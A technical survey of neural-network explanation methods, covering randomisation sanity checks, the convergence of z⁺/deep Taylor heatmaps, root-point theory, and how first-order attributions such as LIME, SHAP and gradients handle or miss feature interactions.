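A network with random weights in its last layer classifies images arbitrarily, so an explanation of its output should differ from an explanation of the trained network's output. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and five other researchers tested for this difference by randomising a network's weights layer by layer, from the last to the first, and comparing each new heatmap with the original.

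Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, applied the test to methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward pass, including deep Taylor decomposition and several forms of LRP. They used 200 images and three networks: a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured the similarity of two heatmaps with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images.

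On VGG-16, the similarity stayed close to 1 for one group of methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of every score, so the researchers also compared the inverted heatmap and kept the higher similarity. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, was the only modified method that passed.

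In a second comparison, Sixt and colleagues used only the trained network and explained its output for the correct class and then for a randomly chosen class. The methods that failed the randomisation test gave almost identical heatmaps for both, while the heatmaps from the other methods had similarities between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, Sixt and colleagues used the z⁺ rule to explain VGG-16's outputs for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. After scaling, the difference between the two heatmaps had an L1 norm of only 0.000371.

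These heatmaps still vary from picture to picture because the shares in the z⁺ rule depend on the activations. They can therefore look sensible, particularly on data sets such as ImageNet, where most pictures have a single labelled object and people rarely ask for a second explanation of the same picture.

### Why the heatmaps converge

For a given image, the z⁺ rule divides each neuron's relevance among its inputs in fixed shares. The shares for a layer form a matrix with one column per neuron. No entry is negative, and each column sums to 1. Passing relevance back through several layers multiplies their matrices.

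An example network stacks several copies of a layer with the neurons max(0, 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) and max(0, 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂). With the input (1, 1), every neuron outputs 1. The table shows how much of one unit of relevance reaches x₁ when it starts at each top neuron.

| Layers | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.610 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.556 |
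| 5 | 0.572 | 0.570 |

Each additional layer averages the shares from the layers below, which brings the two columns closer together, so after five layers the result hardly depends on the starting point.

This would be harmless if the network itself ignored the difference between the two neurons, but a classifier can depend on it. Put two class outputs on top of two such layers, whose final activations are h₁ and h₂:

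| Class output | Value at (1, 1) | z⁺ scores for x₁ and x₂ | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, 11h₁ − 10h₂) | 1 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 1.51 and −0.51 |
| max(0, 11h₂ − 10h₁) | 1 | 0.52 and 0.48 | −0.38 and 1.38 |

The network has no biases and is linear around this input, so gradient times input gives the exact contributions. The second input counts against the first class, and the first input counts against the second class. The z⁺ scores are similar for the two classes and don't show either of these negative contributions.

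Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of the same vector. The upper layers can then change only the overall scale and sign of the heatmap, and normalising the heatmap for display removes the scale.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal when they have no input in common. The neurons max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and max(0, 2x₂ − x₁) violate the orthogonality condition at (1, 1), because the z⁺ rule passes all of the first neuron's relevance to x₁ and all of the second's to x₂. Stacking copies of this layer therefore never mixes their relevance. In convolutional layers, relevance does mix, but more slowly than in fully connected layers, because neurons far apart in the image have separate inputs.

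A theorem about infinitely many layers cannot show how far a real network converges, so Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, passed them back through the network, and measured the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means the resulting vectors point in the same direction. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly all the modified methods. For the z⁺ rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even on the six-layer network, so the problem does not require great depth.

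LRP's αβ-rule also converged at the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1, although that setting allows negative scores. Much larger values of α and β prevented convergence but made the heatmaps noisy. The basic signed LRP rule, which equals gradient times input in these networks, did not converge.

DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for this explanation. Its rule for linear layers lets positive relevance become negative and vice versa. When the researchers removed only that exchange, DeepLIFT also converged.

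### Criticism of the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop deep Taylor decomposition, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank explanation methods. They compared it with an occlusion test on three image networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each picture with blurred ones and recording how much the network's output fell. In this test, several forms of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although they had done worse under randomisation.

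One cause is that the randomisation test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two heatmaps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated heatmaps have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor very small. A method that returned random numbers would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps gradient-based methods in this test.

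Binder and colleagues also show that some similarity after randomisation is legitimate. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of water, no upper layers can make the network respond to it, and the patch's score should stay near zero. When the researchers randomised the upper part of VGG-16 with five different seeds, lake surfaces, skin and grass remained irrelevant each time.

Large activations have a similar effect. Suppose two groups have the same number of neurons, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the weights above them are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution. The strongly activated parts of an image therefore tend to remain important after randomisation.

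Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, retain even more when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones. The part of the LRP heatmap that passed through the skip connection barely changed, which is the correct result.

Integrated gradients fails one version of the randomisation test when the tester discards the signs of the scores, but passes when the tester keeps them. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

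This is a good argument against using SSIM to rank methods, but the objection to the z⁺ rule remains, because comparing two classes in one trained network involves no random weights and the cosine measurements do not use SSIM. Binder and colleagues' VGG-16 heatmaps also come from a mixture of rules, with signed relevance in the fully connected layers, so they do not support using z⁺ throughout.

The occlusion results are also compatible with the objection. If a picture contains one prominent object, a heatmap that marks the object for every class will still highlight the patches whose removal lowers the output. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly unrealistic pictures and that the result depends on how one alters them.

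### The CLEVR-XAI dispute

A benchmark with known answers might settle whether such heatmaps are useful. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, built one from CLEVR, a collection of artificial scenes with questions about the objects in them. A question such as "What shape is the small red thing?" determines which object the network needs in order to answer, so one can check whether the relevance falls on that object.

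The z⁺ rule did particularly well on this benchmark. Arras and colleagues suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks, but the cosine measurements on the six-layer network count against that explanation.

Two of the three researchers who wrote *When Explanations Lie* examined the conflict in 2022. They trained the same type of network on CLEVR to 93.47% accuracy and computed 1,000 z⁺ heatmaps for the correct answer. Explaining a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", did not visibly change the heatmap, but changing the question moved the relevance to other objects.

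The network's design explains this. Its convolutional layers produce an 8 by 8 grid of image features, and the network attaches an encoding of the question to each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of grid positions. Training aligns the question with the image features, so positions that match the question receive more relevance where the question is attached. The layers below preserve that difference, even though information from the final layers has been lost.

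The benchmark result is therefore correct, but it shows only that the z⁺ rule can locate the object a question refers to, not that the heatmap explains the network's answer. If someone altered the last layer so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would stay the same.

However, highlighting the same location for different answers is not always a mistake. The evidence for "cube" and the evidence against "sphere" lie on the same object, so a faithful explanation should highlight that object in both cases. But the z⁺ heatmap does not show which details favour which answer.

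### Mixed rules

LRP's developers had noticed the lack of class sensitivity themselves. Their main remedy, often called LRP-Composite, uses a signed rule in the fully connected layers at the top and the z⁺ or αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

The earlier example shows why this helps. With a signed rule at the first class output, h₁ receives 11 units of relevance and h₂ receives −10. Passing both back with the z⁺ rule gives x₁ a score of 11 × 0.61 − 10 × 0.52 = 1.51 and x₂ a score of −0.51. These scores equal the exact contributions only because the lower layers in the example have no negative weights. The lower layers of a trained network do have negative weights, and the z⁺ rule ignores them.

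Sixt and colleagues found that LRP-Composite makes VGG-16's heatmaps respond to randomisation, but only coarsely. The upper layers can strengthen or weaken whole areas, while the fine detail within each area stays the same. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 by 8 grid, this is roughly like scaling each of 64 squares in the heatmap separately. That may be enough to separate a cat from a dog next to it, but not to show which markings distinguish two breeds.

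On ResNet-50, the heatmaps converged despite the mixture. The network averages over all positions before its single fully connected layer, so the signed rule can do little to distinguish positions. The last convolutional layers also work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few 3 by 3 filters can mix relevance from most of the image.

Contrastive LRP computes one heatmap for the chosen class and one for all the other classes, scales both to the same total, and subtracts the second from the first. In the example, subtracting the second class's scores from the first's gives 0.09 and −0.09. This shows the remaining difference between the classes with the right signs, but it doesn't restore what the backward pass has lost. With five layers of the same kind, the scores would shrink to about 0.002 and −0.002.

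A related method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, subtracts the contributions of negative weights in the final layer only. It also increases class sensitivity, but Sixt and colleagues expect the gain to disappear if more fully connected layers follow the convolutional ones.

By 2019, LRP's developers were recommending combining the basic signed rule, the ε-rule and the γ-rule, and advising users to consider which explanation people would find easiest to understand. Mixed rules clearly improve on using z⁺ everywhere. But a user who selects rules by how the heatmaps look can no longer use the Taylor derivation to justify the choice.

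### Root points and linear regions

The same 2022 follow-up examined that derivation. In a doctoral dissertation, Sixt (2024) summarises the finding that deep Taylor decomposition is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient times input. The four propositions behind this finding apply to expanding relevance layer by layer in general, whichever rule is used.

The first proposition limits the choice of root points. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is guaranteed to be exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input. The relevance at a lower layer depends on the layers above, so the boundaries between their linear regions apply to it too. According to the proposition, expanding layer by layer therefore allows no more freedom in choosing root points than expanding the whole network at once.

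Requiring the root to lie in the network's linear region around the input is too strict for a single layer. For the neurons max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), the z⁺ rule uses the roots (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), respectively. The first neuron is off at (0.25, 0.25), so that point lies outside the network's linear region around (1, 1). The second neuron's expansion there is still exact, because it involves only that neuron, which stays active all the way from the input to the root.

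The proposition matters more in deeper networks. Moving the input to one neuron's root also changes the neighbouring neurons. If the move crosses a fold, the factor between a neuron's activation and its relevance can change abruptly, but Montavon and colleagues treat that factor as constant. Their derivation does not ensure that the root is close enough to avoid crossing a fold.

The follow-up also criticises the requirement that biases be zero or negative, which is supposed to make the all-zero input a root. A neuron with a bias of −1 is off at zero and has a slope of zero there, so an expansion at that point would attribute nothing. The criticism is correct about the all-zero input, but a single neuron still has a usable root on the line from an active input to zero, at the point where the neuron switches off.

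### Fixed and moving root points

The second proposition concerns root points that stay fixed when the input moves slightly. The relevance is then a fixed slope times the distance from a fixed point, so its derivative is simply the slope. By the chain rule, the slopes of successive layers multiply to give the gradient of the whole network. The scores become

Rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(a) + ∂f/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − aᵢ)

If the root a is zero and has no relevance of its own, this is gradient times input.

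The argument is sound, with one adjustment. The formula has a single root a, but the method allows a separate root for each neuron. In a one-layer network, a weighted average of these roots replaces a, and the scores still depend on the same gradient. A fixed root for each linear region would also be a natural choice, since one would have to search for it only once. The method would then have the same instability as the gradient, which Montavon and colleagues wanted to avoid.

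This result does not apply to the w², z⁺ and zᴮ rules because their roots change with the input. For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the z⁺ root is (0.5, 0.5) when the input is (1, 1) and about (0.67, 0.33) when the input is (2, 1).

The third proposition covers such moving roots. The derivative of the relevance has an extra term for how the root moves, and this term affects the scores in the layers below. Since the theory hardly restricts the movement, one can choose a movement that produces almost any explanation.

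Even one neuron shows how much freedom there is. To give its inputs any scores sᵢ that add up to its output, set the root to

aᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ/wᵢ

For max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the point (−0.5, 1.5) is a valid root because x₁ + x₂ − 1 is zero there. This root gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. The only firm limit is that an input with a weight of zero always gets a score of zero.

Montavon and colleagues also say the root should be a possible input and close to the actual one. For this neuron, excluding roots with negative inputs still allows every division of relevance from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. Requiring the nearest possible root would leave only 0.5 and 0.5.

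But the z⁺ rule does not follow that criterion consistently. For max(0, 3x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the nearest root is (0.1, 0.7), which has no negative inputs, but the z⁺ rule uses the more distant root (0.25, 0.25). The objection therefore holds for the theory as people use it, although a stricter version of the theory could determine the scores of a single neuron. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, have a stronger foundation in this respect because four axioms determine them uniquely.

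### Smooth activations

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function would remove the folds and the restriction to one linear region. A common choice is softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. But as the fourth proposition describes, a network with n layers then leads to derivatives of order n, because the relevance at each layer already contains a derivative of the relevance above it, and expanding it again requires a derivative of that derivative.

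These terms complicate the scores, but the proposition does not show that they invalidate them. They also appear only if the root changes with the input, because the slope at a fixed root is constant and its derivative is zero. Smoothness does not make every root usable, however. The full Taylor series of softplus around 0 converges only for inputs within π of 0, and a first-order expansion can be inaccurate at much smaller distances.

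### The experiment with an untrained network

To test whether the usual rules keep their roots in the right region, the 2022 follow-up computed the roots explicitly for a small network. It had three layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per hidden layer, with random weights and biases of at most zero. The researchers drew 1,000 random inputs that gave outputs above 0.1. They examined the basic signed rule and the γ, w² and z⁺ rules, and checked their implementation against an existing software library.

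Two points in the same linear region must have the same gradient, but with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, and none of the four rules reached 100%. For 13.85% of the γ-rule's roots, the network output was exactly the same as for the input. Moving to such a root does not remove what the network responded to, so comparing the input with that root cannot explain the output.

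Although the network was untrained, the counterexample disproves the claim that the rules always find roots in the input's linear region. It does not show how often the rules fail in trained networks. The researchers expect the rules to do worse in larger networks because those have many more regions, but they did not measure this.

The gradient check is also an imperfect measure of the error in the scores. A root can fail the check even when the expansion is exact, as with the two neurons above. A root can also pass when the factor assumed to be constant changes, because that factor can vary with the activations even if every neuron stays active. Measuring how much the factor varies between inputs and roots in trained networks would test the approximation more directly.

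### Later methods

AttnLRP uses no root points and amounts to gradient times input with a few modified gradients, which makes it close to the simpler method in the second proposition.

In language models, it also keeps negative relevance, so the rank-one theorem does not apply to it. Tan and colleagues' comparisons of a wrong token with a correct one depend on this, because a class-insensitive method could not distinguish the two. The case for such scores now rests mainly on faithfulness tests, and the Taylor expansion serves as a way to design rules.

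## What first-order scores leave out

LIME and deep Taylor decomposition can each give identical scores to two functions that combine their features in different ways. This limitation remains even when the methods work exactly as intended, and is separate from noisy samples, badly chosen bandwidths and converging heatmaps.

### Functions that share an explanation

The gradient is the simplest case. The example function f = 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ has the value 7 and the gradient (7, 2) at (1, 2). Its tangent plane at that point is

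g(x₁, x₂) = 7x₁ + 2x₂ − 4

which has the same value and gradient there. The plain gradient and gradient times input are therefore the same for both functions. But the features do not interact in g, while in f their interaction between (0, 0) and (1, 2) is 4. Setting either input to zero on its own does not reveal the difference: without x₁ both functions return 0, and without x₂ both return 3. Only removing both inputs separates them, since f then returns 0 and g returns −4.

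LIME has the same limitation. Suppose that it fits all the features with no penalty, so that its weights are w = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy. Now run LIME on the fitted surrogate instead of the network, using the same samples. The outputs are Zw instead of y, and the new weights are

(ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWZw = w

A network and its own linear surrogate therefore get the same explanation. For AND with equally weighted samples, the surrogate is −0.25 + 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂. LIME gives each feature a weight of 0.5 in both cases, although the features interact in AND and not in the surrogate. (With the library's ridge penalty, the second fit shrinks the weights slightly more.)

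Deep Taylor decomposition gives the same relevance scores at (1, 1) for the AND neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the averaging neuron max(0, x₁/2 + x₂/2). Both neurons return 1 there, and both the w² rule and the z⁺ rule give each input a relevance of 0.5. The root points differ, (0.5, 0.5) for AND and (0, 0) for the average, but a heatmap does not show them.

The neuron's bias causes the confusion. It affects the neuron's output and determines whether the neuron responds to one feature alone, but the formulas that divide the output among the inputs do not contain it. The neuron max(0, 5x₁ + 5x₂ − 9) also returns 1 at (1, 1), and each input also receives a score of 0.5, but the neuron switches off if either input falls to 0.8.

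### The four example functions

The table shows the score each method assigns to each of the two features at (1, 1). For LIME, it shows the weights and R² of the fit with equally weighted samples, and the limit of the weights as the kernel becomes very narrow.

| Function | Output | Interaction | LIME, equal weights | LIME, very narrow kernel | Deep Taylor, z⁺ rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
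| AND | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| OR | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The deep Taylor column requires a specific network for each function. With h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), the networks here are h₂ for AND, max(0, h₁ − h₂) for OR and max(0, h₁ − 2h₂) for XOR.

When both features are present, AND, OR and the average have the same output, the same relevances and, if LIME weights its samples equally, the same LIME weights. But removing one feature lowers the output from 1 to 0 for AND and to 0.5 for the average, and leaves it at 1 for OR. For XOR, both features score zero, as if neither mattered, but removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

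A very narrow kernel distinguishes the four functions, because each weight then equals the change in output when only that feature is turned off. But OR now gets the same weights as a function that ignores both features, and AND gets the same weights as the additive function x₁ + x₂ − 1.

A formula explains both LIME columns. Write I for the interaction. If the sample with both features on has weight p, each sample with one feature off has weight q, and the sample with both off has weight r, then LIME's weight for the first feature is

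w₁ = f(1,0) − f(0,0) + c·I, where c = (1/q + 1/r) / (1/p + 2/q + 1/r)

LIME adds a share c of the interaction to the feature's separate effect. This share is ½ for equal weights, 2/3 for weights of 1, ½ and ¼, and close to 1 for a very narrow kernel. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it came from the interaction.

Fitting LIME with two kernels would reveal the interaction in this small example, because the narrow-kernel weight minus the equal-kernel weight is I/2 in every row. With more features, this difference combines all of a feature's interactions, so it does not show which other features are involved.

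The fit score is 2/3 for both AND and OR, so it shows that the surrogate misses something, but not whether the features have an effect only together or duplicate each other. The surrogate's prediction at (1, 1) does distinguish the two cases here, because it is 0.75 for AND and 1.25 for OR, while the true output is 1 for both. In tabular data, however, LIME's binning can produce a gap between the prediction and the true output even when the features don't interact.

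### Curvature and the linear approximation

For a smooth function, the Hessian limits how wrong the tangent plane can be. Suppose that, near the input x, multiplying a vector by the Hessian never makes it more than L times as long. For any step δ in that neighbourhood, the error of the linear approximation satisfies

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ ½L‖δ‖²

where ∇f is the gradient and ‖δ‖ is the length of the step. The same number limits how far the gradient itself can move:

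‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

In the example function, L is 2. After a step of (0.1, 0.1) from (1, 2), the tangent plane gives 7.90 and the function's value is 7.92. After a step of (1, 1) from the same point, the tangent plane gives 16 and the function's value is 18. The second step is ten times as long as the first, and its error is a hundred times as large. It also changes the gradient from (7, 2) to (9, 4). For steps in this direction, the error and the change in the gradient are as large as the two limits allow. A step of (1, 0) produces no error, because the function is linear in each input separately and the error arises only when both inputs change.

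This connection between error and stability is the main geometric result in this research. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines infidelity as the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, over random perturbations of the input. It shows that if the Hessian's norm is at most L, the gradient's infidelity is also limited, and the gradient changes by at most L·r within a distance r. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) derives a relative version, in which a normalised measure of curvature limits the change in the gradient as a proportion of its size. This is often more useful, because a change of 2 matters more for a gradient of length 1 than for one of length 100.

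A function can be curved without any interaction between its features. For example, x₁² has only one feature, but its gradient changes with x₁, and its tangent line becomes inaccurate away from the point where it is taken. An unstable explanation is therefore only weak evidence that features interact.

### What a gradient rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn the tangent-plane argument into a theorem about classes of functions. In their setup, the reader already knows a class the model belongs to and the model's output at the explained input x₀. They call an explanation informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, it rules out some combination of outputs that this knowledge allowed.

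If we know only that a function is differentiable and what it outputs at x₀, its gradient there gives no information about its outputs on any finite sample of other inputs. We can take any function with the right output at x₀ and change it in a tiny area around x₀ so that it has whatever gradient the explanation reports, without changing its outputs on the sample. This still works if the size of the gradient is limited, and even if the function must stay within a tiny distance of a flat plane, because small ripples can have any slope. Günther and colleagues also prove the result for polynomials of unlimited degree, and a similar one for piecewise linear functions.

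The gradient becomes informative when combined with a limit on curvature, such as L, which restricts how fast the gradient can change. Knowing that the gradient is stable around x₀ also suffices.

The definition sets a low standard, since ruling out a few outputs very close to x₀ counts as informative. The negative result, however, covers every function in the class, including ones that no training procedure would produce. It limits what a reader can conclude without knowing more about the model, but does not show that the gradients of trained networks are meaningless.

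Such failures can occur even without interactions between features. SHAP estimates Shapley values by averaging over the values that missing features could take. Günther and colleagues find that it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the model is a sum of trees that each use a single feature. It becomes informative when the trees have limited depth.

### Why a ReLU network's Hessian is zero

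The curvature bounds are of little use for ReLU networks, because L is zero inside a linear region and no finite L exists across a fold between regions. The accuracy of the explanation then depends on how far the folds are from the input and how much the gradient jumps at them.

For example, the AND neuron's gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1), and its tangent plane there, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is exact as long as the inputs sum to at least 1. When the sum is smaller, the error grows in proportion to the distance from the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. At (0, 0), the plane gives −1 instead of 0, and this error equals the interaction between the inputs, although the Hessian is zero at both points.

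Because of this, earlier methods based on the Hessian fail to detect any interaction in ReLU networks, according to *Explaining Explanations* (2020). Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) explain in *SmoothHess* that averaging the Hessian over random points near the input still gives zero, because a random point almost never lies exactly on a fold.

Averaging the output first and then differentiating gives a different result. For max(0, x₁ + x₂), averaging the output over normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each input gives a function whose mixed derivative is 0.56 on the fold and 0.01 at (1, 1). With a standard deviation of 1, the values are 0.28 and 0.10. Smoothing makes the interaction visible, but its measured size depends on the amount of smoothing. Researchers still need such workarounds. For example, *H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, replaces ReLU with a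 smooth approximation before taking second derivatives.

The choice of output also matters. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities with softmax. In a ReLU network, the logits are linear within each region, but softmax makes the probabilities curved. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) uses this to derive an exact Hessian for a ReLU network's training loss, which depends on the probabilities.

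With two classes, suppose that the difference between the logits is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b in some region, and that p is the resulting probability. The mixed derivative of p is

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)·w₁w₂

With both weights equal to 1 and p = 0.73, this is about −0.09. The features interact in the probability but not in the logits, because a probability rises more slowly as it approaches 1. Such a Hessian therefore does not show how the layers below combine features. Torop and colleagues note that finding interactions in logits, internal neurons or regression outputs still requires smoothing.

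### Are higher-order terms missing?

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, present a method for expanding a network into a high-order Taylor polynomial. To motivate it, they argue that gradient-based methods, in which they include LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and integrated gradients, "omit the higher-order terms, which are important for nonlinear functions". They also argue that surrogate methods such as LIME are mostly linear and not accurate enough.

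The criticism applies to the plain gradient and to a single first-order expansion of a whole network. Montavon and colleagues found that such an expansion failed to account for a large part of the output, even at a nearby root point.

Integrated gradients is an exception. It uses only first derivatives, but the changes in the gradient along its path reflect the higher-order effects, so its scores for the example function include the whole joint term.

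In deep Taylor decomposition, each neuron's expansion is exact, so it has no higher-order terms to omit, and the method distributes the AND neuron's whole interaction among its inputs. However, the method treats the factor relating a neuron's activation to its relevance as constant, which can assign relevance to the wrong inputs even though the scores still add up to the output.

LIME's surrogate is linear in on/off features. Each feature has only two values, and a straight line can fit any two points. If x₁ enters the network as x₁² and switching the feature on changes x₁ from 0 to 3, LIME can represent the effect of 9 exactly. For text and images, then, curvature within a single feature causes no error, and only interactions make the fit inexact if there is no penalty or limit on the number of features. For tables, variation within a bin also adds error.

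Ordinary LIME often fitted poorly in the tests of s-LIME, which gives some support to the charge of inaccuracy. But the poor fit was partly due to LIME's wide neighbourhoods.

Adding Taylor terms would not always help either. For a ReLU network, the Taylor polynomial of any order is the tangent plane. The derivation by Xiao and colleagues assumes functions with enough derivatives, which excludes the folds where ReLU networks produce their interactions. For these networks, the problem with first-order scores is better described as a failure to identify which part of the scores is joint and which features share it, since the scores may already include the whole joint effect.

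### How scores divide an interaction

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, describe this mixing in general. They expand the network around a baseline b and sort the Taylor terms by the features involved. Adding up the terms that involve only feature i gives its independent effect ψ(i). Adding up the terms that involve exactly the features in a set S gives the interaction effect J(S). The output is then

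f(x) = f(b) + Σ ψ(i) + Σ J(S)

where the second sum runs over all sets of two or more features. They prove that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that requires no derivatives. For two features, it is the four-corner difference.

Their central result is that the scores of fourteen methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, are weighted sums of these effects. The methods differ in the weights. One of their examples is a network that recognises a study room from the presence of a book, a desk and a lamp:

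f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

When all three objects are present, the output is 5. The book's independent effect contributes 3, and a three-way interaction contributes 2. The regression formula gives LIME's weights, although LIME is not among the fourteen methods.

| Method | Book | Desk | Lamp | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5 |
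| LIME, equal weights | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Removing one object at a time | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients give each object a third of the interaction. LIME with equal weights gives each a quarter and omits the remaining quarter. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time, counts the full interaction three times because removing any of the objects eliminates the interaction. None of the rows shows that the desk and lamp each have an effect only when the other two objects are present.

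A model with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 effects, counting each feature's own effect and every interaction, but a first-order explanation gives only n scores. With ten features, there are 1,023 effects, and ten scores that are weighted sums of those effects cannot determine them all without further assumptions.

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful division:

- The method should account for nearly all the Taylor terms.
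- It should not assign an effect to a feature that is not involved in it.
- The shares of each effect should add up to that effect.

Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy all three criteria, while occlusion violates the last. According to the analysis, gradient times input and LRP's ε-rule violate the first because both use only first-order terms.

Whether gradient times input omits the interaction in the example function depends on the point of expansion. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), it counts the interaction twice. Its scores match the first-order terms, apart from their sign, only in an expansion around the input itself.

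Deep Taylor decomposition violates the second principle in this analysis. If several inputs lower a neuron's output, the z⁺ rule may assign the interactions among them to inputs that raise it. However, the method assumes that biases are zero or negative. With a zero baseline, a ReLU neuron then returns zero when only inputs that lower its output are on, so those inputs have no interactions among themselves. The violation requires a positive bias, a nonzero baseline or a smooth activation function. Real classifiers do have some positive biases, so the violation can occur in practice.

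The same analysis explains the earlier result for max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). The first input has an independent effect of 2, the second has none, and their interaction is −1. The z⁺ rule assigns the entire interaction to the first input, which gives scores of 1 and 0. Shapley values split it equally, which gives 1.5 and −0.5. The second input is missing from the z⁺ heatmap because it acts only by weakening the first input's effect.

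The experiments support the formulas for only some of the methods. Deng and colleagues compared the actual scores of seven methods with those the formulas predict from first-order and second-order terms. The average error was at most 0.16% for quadratic functions and 2.69% for small sigmoid networks trained on MNIST. But the baseline was the input plus random noise, and two orders of terms are probably enough that close to the input. They did not run this test on deep Taylor decomposition or the other backward-passing methods, because their formulas for those methods mainly describe a single layer.

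The principles also do not require a method to reveal interactions. Measured from (0, 0), the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.5 for each input under AND, OR and the average, so a method can divide every effect fairly and still give these three different functions the same explanation.

### One neighbourhood at a time

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight explanation methods each fit a linear model to the network near the input. The methods disagree because they differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether the linear model must match the network's outputs or its slopes.

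| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Extremely small random shifts | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Normally distributed shifts | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Normally distributed shifts | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Features switched off, weighted by the exponential kernel | Outputs |
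| KernelSHAP | Features switched off, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of switching them off. Deep Taylor decomposition is not one of the eight methods.

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear model fits the network in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between the network and the best possible linear model. No linear explanation of a nonlinear network therefore fits everywhere.

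For a network f with two on/off features, the interaction I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) determines how closely a linear model can fit all four points. The same combination of outputs is zero for any linear model, so the model's errors must combine to I, and at least one must be |I|/4 or more in size. LIME with equal weights reaches this minimum, while a very narrow kernel concentrates the error at (0, 0). No choice of kernel can remove the error. The same minimum applies to deep Taylor relevances if a reader adds them up to predict the output when features are removed.

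The theorem is limited in practice because the neighbourhood with the large error may contain only inputs that nobody cares about. It still implies that users should decide which changes to the input matter before choosing a method.

To help users choose an explanation method, Han and colleagues propose testing whether it recovers the coefficients of a linear network. With continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input return each coefficient multiplied by its input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the methods that pass for continuous data, and methods such as LIME for on/off data. But this test assumes that the user wants to know how sensitive the output is to each feature. Someone who asks how much each feature contributed would want the coefficient multiplied by the input.

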